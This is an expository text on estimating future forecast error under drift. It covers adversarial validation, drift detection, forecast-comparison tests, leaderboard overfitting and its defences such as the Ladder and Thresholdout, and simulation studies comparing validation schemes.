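In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the tournament to choose the model type and the length of its training data together. On monthly returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016, it explained 4.9 per cent of the variation, 14 per cent more than the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession it explained 2.7 per cent, against 0.9 for the shortest fixed window, but in 2008 it explained 4.1 per cent, against 3.9 for the best long window.

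### What the test inputs can reveal

Competition organisers often release the inputs of the test period but hide the labels. Entrants can then use adversarial validation to check whether the inputs have changed. FastML's *Adversarial validation, part one* presents the method as a way to build a better validation set. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the steps, which are to remove the original labels, mark each training row 0 and each test row 1, and train a classifier to predict the mark. Entrants should then measure the classifier's AUC on rows left out of its training. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random test row a higher score than a random training row. A value near 0.5 means the classifier can't separate the two sets, and a value of 1 means it separates them perfectly. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Validation, Explained*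 (2016) reports 0.5 for one competition's data and 0.87 for another's.

This works for covariate shift because a change in P(x) makes some inputs more common in one set than in the other. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a row probability p of being from the test set, then p/(1 − p) estimates how many times as common such rows are in the test period. Suppose the retailer discounted on 20 per cent of training days and will discount on 50 per cent of test days, and the model's average error is 30 on discount days and 10 on other days. Ordinary validation gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for discount days and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the rest, so the weighted error is 0.2 × 2.5 × 30 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 10 = 20. This is the correct error for the test period if customers respond to discounts as before.

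Pan, Pham and colleagues tried the method at Uber and on seven public data sets with tests in successive phases (*Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems*, 2020). Their "concept drift" is a change in the inputs. On six of the seven, the AUC was between 98 and 100 per cent, even with the date columns removed. Dropping the features that distinguished the test rows raised the test score on those six. Weighting the training rows, or validating on those most like the test rows, did worse than doing nothing, probably because hardly any training rows resemble test rows when the classifier separates the sets almost perfectly. In forecasting, a near-perfect AUC is common because any input that trends, such as a running total of customers, reveals the date. Picking test-like rows also scatters the validation days, which brings back the leakage between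 neighbouring days.

A large shift in the inputs does not always harm forecasts either. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) measured nine shifts in road traffic data, such as weekday to weekend, and their effect on the errors of two pretrained forecasting models. Seven did no harm. The largest increase in error, up to 29 per cent, came from the shift with the lowest severity score in its data set. Both models rescale each stretch of history by its own mean and spread before forecasting, so a road with half its usual traffic but the same daily pattern still looks normal after rescaling.

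Adversarial validation can't detect concept drift when the test labels are hidden, because the classifier uses only the inputs and the train-or-test mark. Suppose the rival shop opens and sales fall by a quarter, while the retailer's prices, discounts and weekdays follow the same pattern as before. The classifier's rows, and therefore its AUC, are the same as they would have been without the rival. Inputs built from recent sales don't help, because for the test rows they include sales only up to day 1,000.

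*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved for classifiers in general that, without further assumptions, a model's accuracy on unlabelled test rows can be worked out only if the training data and test inputs together determine P(y | x) in the test period. More unlabelled rows don't help, because they improve the estimate of P(x) but give no information about P(y | x). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise found, in tests on two domains, that pure concept drift left all of its label-free warning measures unchanged.

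### When early labels arrive

A forecaster can look for concept drift directly once organisers release the true values for an early phase, or the retailer's accounts for those weeks come in. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes the usual approach, which compares a model's error rate in a current window with that in an earlier reference window.

Suppose the errors for the 14 public days average 26, while those for 56 reference days average 20 with a standard deviation of 8. The reference days are the stand-in public phases of four walk-forward folds. The standard error of the difference is 8 × √(1/14 + 1/56), or about 2.4, so the rise of 6 is 2.5 standard errors. That is good evidence of a change if the days are independent, and weaker if they are correlated. Detecting a rise of 3 as clearly would take about 44 public days, even if the reference average were known exactly. The reference days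 also have to be as far from their last label as the public days are, or the ordinary loss of accuracy at longer horizons will look like drift.

Error-based detectors can miss drift too. The relation between inputs and sales can change without changing the old model's error, even though a retrained model would now do better. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) constructs such a case, and popular detectors miss it.

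In the contest that supplied Pan and colleagues' public data, organisers released each phase's labels before the next phase began, and the winning teams retrained on them. Pan and colleagues object that retraining repairs a model only after it has forecast badly. The objection is fair for a change in the inputs, but with concept drift no one could have acted on the data any earlier. A competition that shows only a public score gives entrants even less information, because they can't tell on which days the errors rose.

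### Sudden changes and seasons

An abrupt change during the gap or the private phase, such as the rival opening on day 1,015 or day 1,043, doesn't affect any earlier score. The bounded-drift calculation, which assumes that no daily change exceeds D, doesn't apply to it. Without that assumption, the only remaining limit is M, the full range of the loss.

Past errors can still suggest how often such changes happen. If the retailer's errors jumped twice in 1,000 days and jumps arrive at random, the chance of at least one between day 1,001 and day 1,084 is about 15 per cent. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two events, and it doesn't indicate the date or size of the next jump.

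Seasonal drift is the exception, because the same change has happened before. The retailer's test period is days 1,029 to 1,084. The same weeks a year earlier are days 665 to 720, counting back 364 days to keep the weekdays aligned. A fold that imitates the competition in that season trains on labels up to day 636, skips days 637 to 664, and validates on days 665 to 720.

This fold is a better guide than the latest one, which scores days 945 to 1,000, if the seasonal change is large enough. Let S be the change in the model's expected loss between the two parts of the year, and let slow drift add at most D per day as before. The latest fold is 84 days from the test period, so its error estimate can be off by up to S + 84D, while the year-old fold's can be off by up to 364D. By these limits, the year-old fold is better when S exceeds 280D, which is 0.28 when D = 0.001. S may well be that large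 for a toy shop whose test period includes Christmas, but probably not for a shop selling light bulbs. S measures loss, so a model that already handles Christmas well has a small S even if sales triple. The year-old fold's estimate is also pessimistic in one respect, because its model trains on only one earlier example of the season, whereas the final refit has two.

Han and colleagues' algorithm can't use such a fold because it averages over an unbroken run of recent periods, and they list seasons as a problem for later work. Baranovski's analysis adds that an old fold from the right season helps only if the recent training window also resembles that season's conditions. On the flight data, using only folds from the same calendar month was barely better than equal weights when each fold used all the month's flights. It was worse with samples of 2,000 or fewer, because it uses only one fold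 in twelve. A predictor other than departure hour was best in 49 of the 186 months, but that predictor was best again in the same month a year later only 12 per cent of the time.

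## How small test samples and repeated submissions distort scores

Even without drift, the public score would be a poor guide to the private ranking, because fourteen days is a small sample, entrants keep the best of many scores, and they use earlier scores to design later submissions. The simplest case is a comparison of two models that nobody has tuned to the leaderboard.

### How many days a correlated phase is worth

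Correlation between neighbouring days makes a score less precise, and the effective sample size shows by how much. It is the number of independent days that would measure the average loss as precisely as the n correlated days at hand:

n_eff = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρ_k is the correlation between losses k days apart. If the correlation is 0.5 at one day and halves with each further day, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 and n_eff is n/3. The 14 public days then count as about 4.7 independent days, and the 42 private days as 14. (An exact formula for short series gives 5.2 and 14.5.)

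Suppose model A's true average lead over model B is 0.2 standard deviations of the daily difference between their losses. Averaged over 4.7 effective days, the difference has a standard error of 1/√4.7, or 0.46 standard deviations. A's true lead is therefore 0.43 standard errors, and if the average difference is roughly normal, B gets the better public score 33 per cent of the time.

| Days scored | Effective days | B wins, correlated days | B wins, if days were independent |
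|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4.7 | 33% | 23% |
| 42 | 14 | 23% | 10% |
| 200 | 67 | 5% | 0.2% |

The worse model also scores better in the private phase 23 per cent of the time. If chance affects the two phases independently, they rank the models differently 41 per cent of the time, even without drift or overfitting.

### Comparing two models on the same days

These figures use daily differences because both models tend to have larger errors on the same days, such as a rainy Saturday. If each model's daily loss averages about 20 with a standard deviation of 8, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 8 × √(2 × 0.1), or 3.6. On 14 independent days, the standard error of the comparison is about 1.0 if the analyst subtracts the losses day by day, and 3.0 if the analyst treats the two averages as unrelated. A's lead of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.7,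 or 3.6 per cent of the average loss, which would matter to many competitors.

Economists usually test such differences with the Diebold-Mariano test, which dates from 1995. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, set it out as follows. Let d_t be the loss of one forecast on day t minus the loss of the other, and let d̄ be the average of d_t over T days. The statistic is

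DM = √T × d̄ / σ̂,

where σ̂² estimates the long-run variance, γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …), and γ_k is the covariance between differences k days apart. The test calls the forecasts different, at the 5 per cent level, if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Since γ₀ is the ordinary variance, Tγ₀/σ² is the effective sample size, and the test amounts to dividing the average difference by a standard error that allows for correlation. For models A and B, the expected size of DM is 0.43 after 14 days. It reaches 1.96 only after about 290 days, and even then the test would detect the difference only half the time.

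Small samples need further corrections. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, multiplies DM by a factor that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997,

√((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T),

where h is the horizon. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) then compares the result with a Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which for 14 days raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.16. With T = 14 and h = 7, the factor is 0.53, so it roughly halves the statistic. With h = 29, the retailer's shortest horizon, it comes out at 1.04 and would strengthen the evidence. The correction makes no sense when the horizon is longer than the test. *Forecasting in the Fog* had more than 200 observations.

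The test also becomes unreliable when the differences are too strongly correlated over time. Coroneo and Iacone show that it loses power as correlation rises and, past a certain point, often indicates a difference between equally good forecasts. Naive benchmarks often cause this problem because their errors persist, so a good forecast can be harder to tell apart from a poor benchmark than from a nearly equal rival. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 per cent, the central bank's target. The test did not show that the model was better, even at short horizons, where the constant was less accurate.

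A small test sample provides even less evidence about forecasts of rare events. Suppose the retailer asks for a stock level that sales should exceed on only one day in 20. The 14 public days will contain 0.7 such days on average, and about half the time they will contain none. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) treats the number of these misses as the real sample size. If no outcome falls outside either of two forecast intervals, only their widths differ, and the Diebold-Mariano test favours the narrower one even if the wider one is correct. In a simulation with 250 periods, the test still favoured the narrower interval in 12 per cent of samples, although the probability of a sample with no misses was below 0.1 per cent.

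### Why thousands of series are not thousands of tests

A retailer with 1,000 shops has 14,000 public scores rather than 14, but they are not independent, because a heatwave or a national holiday affects every shop at once. If the loss differences of any two shops on the same day have a correlation of r, averaging over N shops is as precise as averaging over N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent shops. With N = 1,000 and r = 0.1, that is 9.9 independent shops, and adding 9,000 more shops raises it only to 10. If the correlation between days is the same as before, averaging all 14,000 scores is as precise as averaging about 46 independent ones.

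In *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020) study how to compare two forecasters across many series. They model the difference between the forecasters' losses on each series at each date as a constant for that series, plus its response to shocks that all series share, plus a remainder. Averaging over more series removes the remainder but leaves the shared shocks, so the precision of the comparison grows with the square root of the number of dates, not of the number of dates times the number of series. They compared growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016 and found strong evidence of shared shocks in the loss differences.

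One of their tests is easy to apply. The analyst averages the loss differences across all shops for each day, which leaves 14 numbers, and runs a Diebold-Mariano test on those. In simulations with 100 series and 30 dates, the test wrongly found a difference about 7 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5. It does not make up for having only 14 dates. The drift calculation supposed that a chain of thousands of shops can measure its expected loss from a single day, which is true only if the shops' errors are nearly independent.

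### The best of many submissions

The best public score among 100 submissions is usually too good. If all 100 are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score is on average 2.5 standard errors better than the true score. This excess grows slowly with the number of submissions, from 1.5 standard errors for 10 to 3.2 for 1,000.

A common approximation, √(2 ln N) standard errors, overstates how far the best of N equally good submissions is expected to score above their true level. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses it for a public chatbot ranking where a developer could privately test many versions and publish the best. With a standard error of 6.34 points and 50 identical versions, the approximation gives 17.7 points, while the exact expected value is 14.3. For 100 submissions, the approximation gives 3.0 standard errors instead of 2.5.

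Real submissions are seldom independent, because entrants mostly submit variants of one model. If any two scores have a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), because the error that all submissions share cannot help one beat another. With r = 0.9 the best of 100 looks 0.8 standard errors too good, and with r = 0.99 only 0.25. For the retailer, whose standard error over 4.7 effective days is 8/√4.7 = 3.7, the excess is 9.3 for independent submissions and 2.9 when r = 0.9. The smaller figure is still 15 per cent of an average loss of 20.

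Choosing the submission with the best score helps if the submissions differ in quality. Suppose the standard deviation of their true losses is half the standard error of their scores. The best-scoring of 100 submissions will then look about 2.8 standard errors better than the average submission, but its true advantage will be about 0.56 standard errors. The entrant should therefore expect about four-fifths of the apparent lead to disappear.

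Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck*, estimated this effect for 14 benchmarks of language models. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all tasks. They then scaled this excess down to the full number of tasks. The top scores were an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top two of 173 models both scored 79.2 per cent, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

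If all 173 models had been equally good and their results independent, the excess would have been about 5 points. Differences in ability and correlated results both reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It cut the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. However, the correction assumes that tasks are independent. For a dated test phase, the analyst would have to resample whole blocks of days, and a 14-day phase contains only two separate weeks.

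### Climbing a leaderboard without looking at the data

The submissions considered so far did not depend on earlier scores. When they do, the error can grow much faster. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack that an entrant can carry out without opening the data, in a competition where each hidden label is 0 or 1.

1. Submit many lists of random 0s and 1s. Each gets about half the labels wrong.
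2. Keep the lists that score slightly better than half.
3. For each label, submit the majority vote of the lists kept.

A random list that scores above 50 per cent matches the hidden public labels slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote over many such lists adds up these small advantages. Blum and Hardt used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 were public. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions bring the vote's public error down from 50 per cent to about 39 per cent. Its error on the other 8,000 labels stays at 50 per cent, because the scores contain no information about them.

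When submissions can depend on earlier scores, k of them can make the public score wrong by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of public labels. If the submissions are fixed in advance, the largest error grows only with √(log k / n). With 4,000 labels, the usual bound gives a 95 per cent probability that the scores of 100 fixed submissions are all within 3.2 percentage points of their true errors, and for 10,000 fixed submissions the margin is only 4.0 points. Rounding the published scores does not help unless it is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 0.016 here, and Kaggle rounded to five decimal places.

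A short forecasting phase is even easier to exploit. If the public score is an average squared error over 14 days, an entrant can raise the forecast for one day by 10 units, submit again, and calculate that day's true sales from the change in the score. Fourteen such submissions after a first one reveal sales for the whole public phase. The entrant can then train on those 14 days, the most recent available, so in this case the gain carries over to the private phase. Organisers of medical competitions also worry about this, according to *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016).

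### The Ladder and its repairs

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, η.

1. Start with a best loss of infinity.
2. Compute the public loss of each new submission.
3. If the loss is below the displayed best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, display the old best again.

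Losses lie between 0 and 1 and each displayed improvement must be at least about η, so the displayed loss can improve only about 1/η times. A list of when those improvements happened and what the new values were contains everything the entrant has learnt from the leaderboard. This limits how many different submissions the feedback could have led to, so the ordinary bound for fixed submissions can cover all of them at once. η must be large enough to limit the information given away but small enough to show real progress. With the best η, the displayed loss is within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true loss of the best submission so far, where n is the number of test examples and k, the number of submissions, enters only through its logarithm. No method can do better than order √(log k / n).

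Nobody knows the right η in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin from the data. It requires a new submission to beat the best one so far by at least one standard error of their paired difference. Under the random-vote attack, this version showed only a small bias. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed.

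An entrant can follow the same rule privately. With a standard deviation of 3.6 for the daily difference and 4.7 effective days, the retailer's margin is about 1.7, or 8 per cent of the average loss. A change that makes no real difference passes 16 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for one that is better by 0.7 and 8 per cent for one that is worse by 0.7. Blum and Hardt suggest that many analysts already work roughly this way, which might explain why reusing test data sometimes does little harm. Finding out whether it does harm in practice requires records from many competitions.

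The Ladder protects poorly against overfitting when the test set is small. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated 120 rows of data, split about equally between training, public and final scoring, with 1,000 inputs unrelated to the outcome. Their attacker submitted one model per input and noted which input caused the last improvement in the displayed score. The attacker then submitted that input paired with each of the others, and kept adding inputs this way for ten rounds in total, making almost 10,000 submissions. The final model had a public squared error of about 0.4, while the expected error on new data was about 1.

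They proposed adding noise to the displayed score by averaging it over random resamples of the public rows. Ten resamples hid the improvements well, but 1,000 left them visible. An attacker could still submit the same model many times and average the noise away, so they advise organisers to keep a limit on submissions or reject identical ones.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best score and to any score it displays. Its error is provably of order n^(−0.4). Hardt also proved that a leaderboard whose displayed improvements stay very close to the actual public scores cannot achieve an error of lower order than n^(−1/3), so the noise is necessary. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

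| | Order of error | 4,000 public labels | 14 public labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | n^(−1/3) | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Shaky Ladder | n^(−0.4) | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Best conceivable | n^(−1/2) | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Losses range from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.35 makes a score almost worthless. In Hardt's simulations, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, where n is the number of labels, mostly stopped the attack. That standard deviation is about 0.05 for 4,000 labels but 0.8 for 14, which would make the score useless. For a two-week phase, a strict limit on submissions is the only practical protection.

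### The reusable holdout

The Ladder protects a leaderboard, but analysts face the same problem when they check every idea against one holdout of their own. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that if an analyst gets exact averages, the data needed for accurate answers can grow in proportion to the number of questions, because each question may depend on earlier answers. Adding carefully chosen noise to the answers reduces this growth to a power of the logarithm of the number of questions, but the method that achieves this is far too slow for large problems.

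*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a more practical method called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through a program.

1. Compute the model's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a little noise, return the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
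3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

In one experiment, the training and holdout sets each had 10,000 rows, with random labels and 10,000 random inputs. An analyst chose 500 inputs whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then scored a classifier built from them on the same holdout. Its measured accuracy was more than 63 per cent, although no classifier could do better than 50 per cent. With Thresholdout, a method for reusing a holdout set, the reported accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the truth. Thresholdout allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of ideas that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

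A forecaster could use the scores from earlier walk-forward folds as the training scores and the score from the latest fold as the holdout score. Under drift, however, the two can differ without any overfitting, and changes in the data would then use up a budget meant for overfitted ideas.

### What a dated test phase breaks

The main guarantees for the Ladder, the Shaky Ladder and Thresholdout assume that the test rows are independent draws from one fixed source and that the goal is to estimate the loss over that source. In a dated phase the days are correlated, so 14 rows contain less information than 14 independent rows would. The goal is also to predict well in the later private phase, and even a public score perfectly protected against overfitting does not measure the loss there.

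*Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer, 2022) partly extends the theory to correlated data. It defines ψ, a measure of how much all the other rows can reveal about a single row in the worst case over their values. Methods like those of Dwork and colleagues keep their guarantees with an extra error of at most 2ψ, and in some cases the extra error is proportional to ψ. This bound is useful when the dependence is weak. But if daily sales follow the usual model in which each day is half the previous day's value plus normally distributed noise, extreme values on neighbouring days almost determine the day between them. In that case ψ is 1, and the bound allows an extra error of 2 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) still describes the correlated case as far less well understood than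 the independent one.

Dwork and colleagues show that if an analyst has received only b yes-or-no answers from a holdout, a false result that would have had probability β for a model fixed in advance has probability at most 2^b × β. The proof counts the possible sequences of answers and assumes nothing about the data, so the bound holds even when observations are correlated. If an entrant has asked ten times whether a change improved the public score, a fluke with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for a fixed model could have a chance of up to about 10 per cent. The analyst still has to calculate β using the effective sample size, and the bound covers only the public phase, not the later one.

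### Combining a validation score with a public score

Entrants often have two estimates of the same quantity, such as how much better a new model is than the old one, with one from their own validation and one from the leaderboard. If the estimates are unbiased and their errors independent, the most precise weighted average weights each in proportion to 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard error). With standard errors of 1 for validation and 2 for the public score, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/4, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling to add up to one. The retailer's latest fold scores 56 days and the public phase 14, so their standard errors have this ratio if both periods have similar daily variation.

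Suppose the new model is better by 2 in validation and worse by 1 on the public score. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 in its favour, with a standard error of √(1/(1 + 1/4)), or 0.89. An entrant who relied on the public score alone would drop the model.

Drift reduces the weight of the validation estimate. If the models' true difference typically changes by a between the validation period and the public phase, the variance of that estimate rises from 1 to 1 + a², and its weight falls to 4/(5 + a²).

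| Expected drift, a | Weight on validation | Weight on public score | Combined standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.80 |

Drift after the public phase doesn't change the weights if it is unrelated to the earlier drift. For example, a rival that opens on day 1,043 makes both estimates out of date by the same amount. This later drift does make the combined estimate less certain. If the drift's typical size is b, the combined estimate's variance rises by b².

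Entrants can estimate a from their own folds by measuring how much the difference in loss between two models changed from one fold to the next, beyond what sampling error would explain. Drift that hurts both models equally cancels out, so a is often smaller than the drift in either model's loss.

The weights are also only appropriate if nobody chose the model for its public score. If the entrant picked it as the best of 100 on the leaderboard, its public score is too good on average, and a weight of 0.2 carries a fifth of the excess into the weighted score. Choosing among all the candidates by weighted score at least reduces the effect of a lucky fortnight on the choice.

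## Experiments on estimating future error

To weigh a validation score against a public score, an entrant needs to know how far validation scores usually are from the later error. Researchers measure this by hiding the last part of a series and using each validation scheme to estimate the model's error from the earlier part alone. They then train the model on the whole earlier part, score it on the hidden part, and subtract this later error from the estimate. If shuffled cross-validation estimates an error of 18 and the later error is 20, the difference is −2, so the estimate was optimistic. Repeating this on hundreds of series shows the average difference (the bias) and how much the differences vary.

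### Series that do not drift

A series is stationary if its average, its spread and the correlations between its values stay the same over time. Training on later data does less harm in such a series, because later values behave like earlier ones. The remaining danger is leakage between neighbouring rows.

In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) found that shuffled cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated. These models predict a series only from its own past values. The note gives the example of a model that uses more past values than it needs, such as the last seven days when only the last three matter.

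Suppose sales on any day depend on the previous three days plus a random surprise, and the analyst scores day 500 and trains on day 501. The training row contains the sales of day 500 as an input, but the model learns from it only how sales respond to earlier sales. The surprise on day 501 is unrelated to the surprise on day 500, so it does not help the model predict the part of day 500 that it gets wrong. If the model used only the previous day's sales, its errors would also contain the effects of the other two days. Errors on neighbouring days would then be correlated, and the training rows could reveal part of the sales being predicted.

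R-bloggers' *Cross-validation for time series* (2016), a post by Hyndman about new functions for a forecasting package, leaves out the condition on the errors and recommends the method for any model whose inputs are past values of the series. That is too broad for long horizons. If each day's sales are 0.9 times the previous day's plus a surprise, even the best possible forecast 29 days ahead misses by the accumulated surprises of those 29 days. The forecast for the following day misses by nearly the same surprises, so the two errors have a correlation of about 0.9. The result therefore does not cover the retailer's forecasts. It also does not cover models that use prices or weather.

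The result holds up in simulations, within its limits. Bergmeir and colleagues tested it on simulated stationary series of 200 values. Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the test with eleven validation schemes and simulated each of three kinds of series 1,000 times. A rule-based regression model predicted one value ahead. Each scheme estimated the model's error from the first 140 values, and its error on the last 60 served as the true error.

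| Simulated series | Most accurate estimates | Walk-forward with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each value depends on the last three | walk-forward with a gap | best of the eleven |
| Each value depends on the current and previous surprise | blocked folds with rows removed on each side | in the weakest group, with the other walk-forward schemes |
| Monthly pattern modelled on accidental deaths in the US | no clear winner | close to the others |

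Cross-validation generally beat a single holdout at the end of the data in all three cases. The scheme with a gap skipped one of ten blocks, or 14 values, between training and scoring, although the model always forecast the next value. It is unclear why the gap helped on the first kind of series, and it gave no advantage on the second.

### Steady drift over ten seasons

Hornung and colleagues simulated steady drift in one direction. Each outcome was a weighted sum of three inputs plus noise, and two other inputs had no effect. The averages of the three useful inputs, the general level of the outcome and the size of the noise could each change linearly over time, with strengths ranging from none to strong. Apart from this drift, neighbouring rows were independent, so any optimism in the error estimates came from drift and not from leakage between rows.

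The experiments divided the period into ten seasons, trained linear models and random forests on the first eight, and measured the true error on 200,000 new rows at each of five moments from the end of the eighth season to the end of the tenth. The training data had 100, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 rows. The validation schemes were shuffled eight-fold validation, walk-forward validation season by season, and a holdout that trained on seven seasons and scored the eighth. Walk-forward and holdout also had versions with a one-season buffer between the training and validation data, so the buffered holdout trained on six seasons, skipped the seventh and scored the eighth.

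Shuffled and walk-forward validation were too optimistic in most settings. The plain holdout gave a mostly unbiased estimate of the error just after the training period, but the true error often rose quickly after that. The buffered holdout's estimate of the error somewhat further ahead was realistic in many cases and slightly optimistic in others.

A simplified example reproduces this pattern. Suppose sales rise by one unit per season and the inputs contain no information about the date. The model then predicts the average sales level over its training seasons. Drift increases its squared error by the square of the number of seasons between the middle of the training period and the day it forecasts.

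| | Trained on seasons | Scored on | Squared error added by drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled folds | 1 to 8, mixed | 1 to 8, mixed | 5.3 |
| Walk-forward | 1, then 1 to 2, up to 1 to 7 | the next season each time | 7.3 |
| Holdout | 1 to 7 | season 8 | 16.1 |
| Holdout with buffer | 1 to 6 | season 8 | 20.3 |
| True error | 1 to 8 | end of season 8 | 16.0 |
| True error | 1 to 8 | middle of season 9 | 20.3 |
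| True error | 1 to 8 | middle of season 10 | 30.3 |
| True error | 1 to 8 | end of season 10 | 36.0 |

Walk-forward validation underestimates future error here because its early folds have short histories. A model trained on season 1 and scored on season 2 is one season out of date on average, while the final model is 4.5 seasons out of date by the middle of season 9.

The buffered holdout has the same weakness. It scores days that are on average 1.5 seasons after its last label, the same distance as from the end of the final training data to the middle of season 10. Yet it gives 20.3 instead of 30.3, because the final model has two more seasons of history, so the middle of its training data is further from the days it predicts. Matching the gap is therefore not enough if the training period grows and the model can't give old data less weight. If every model, including the final one, trained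 on only the latest four seasons, drift would add 6.3 both in each walk-forward fold and in the middle of season 9.

When drift was weak or absent, walk-forward validation instead clearly overestimated the error, because its first models had so little training data. Because the bias changes sign with the strength of the drift, no fixed correction can remove it. When only the inputs drifted, shuffled validation still underestimated the error of random forests, but not that of linear models, which could extrapolate the simulation's linear relations.

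The holdout's estimates had high variance, since with 100 training rows the eighth season contains only 12 or 13 rows to score. Hornung and colleagues still prefer the holdout because its estimates came much closer to the true error than those of the biased schemes. They also advise retraining often.

### Drift of other kinds

Old data mislead most consistently when a series drifts steadily in one direction. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) tested other patterns of change, simulating 1,000 autoregressive series of 10,000 values for each pattern. The changes were mostly small, around 10 per cent. Some series changed in average level, others in the strength of the link between successive values (the coefficients), and others in the size of the noise. The validation schemes used the first 80 per cent of each series,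 and the last 20 per cent gave the true error.

The next table gives the typical miss for a linear model, calculated as the square root of Schnaubelt's mean squared miss. Misses are in percentage points of unexplained variance, so a scheme that estimates 30 per cent when the later figure is 34 per cent has a miss of 4.

| Scheme | No drift | Average jumps | Coefficients fade | Coefficients jump | Coefficients cycle |
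|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled folds | 1.8 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 5.3 |
| Blocked folds | 1.8 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 5.1 |
| Blocked folds, five rows dropped each side | 1.8 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 5.1 |
| Walk-forward, growing window | 1.9 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Walk-forward, scoring all later data each time | 2.0 | 12.4 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| Holdout, last 30 per cent | 2.1 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
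| Holdout, last 10 per cent | 3.0 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 7.0 |

Cross-validation estimated future error best when there was no drift, which agrees with Bergmeir and colleagues. It was also best when the coefficients followed a cycle, probably because the hidden period resembled conditions somewhere in the training data. When the coefficients faded or jumped, the schemes that trained only on earlier data did better. Shuffling did especially badly when the average level jumped, because the model could learn the local level from the neighbours of each scored row.

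Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a series in which each value depends only on the previous one. Let φₜ be the coefficient in the middle of the training period, φᵥ the coefficient at the time of scoring, and n the number of training rows. Leaving out a term for curvature within the training period, the share of variance explained is about

φᵥ² − (φᵥ − φₜ)² − (1 − φₜ²)/n.

The middle term is the error added by drift, and the last is the error added by having limited data. If the coefficient falls from 0.55 to 0.50, drift adds 0.0025. With 100 training rows, limited data adds 0.0070, nearly three times as much as drift. With 10,000 rows it adds 0.00007, and the error from drift is about 36 times as large. The two errors are equal at about 280 rows. Walk-forward folds trained on as little as 40 per cent of the data, so they overstate the error from limited data, while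 cross-validation understates the error from drift.

The approximation also helps to reconcile Schnaubelt's results with those of Hornung and colleagues, because the stronger the drift, the more worthwhile it is to accept extra variance in return for a small bias. When the coefficients faded, every scheme was too optimistic, by 3.2 points on average for shuffled folds, 1.8 for walk-forward with a growing window and 0.8 for the last 10 per cent. The latest holdout was again the least biased, but its estimates varied so much between series that its typical miss was 3.4 points, compared with 3.1 for walk-forward.

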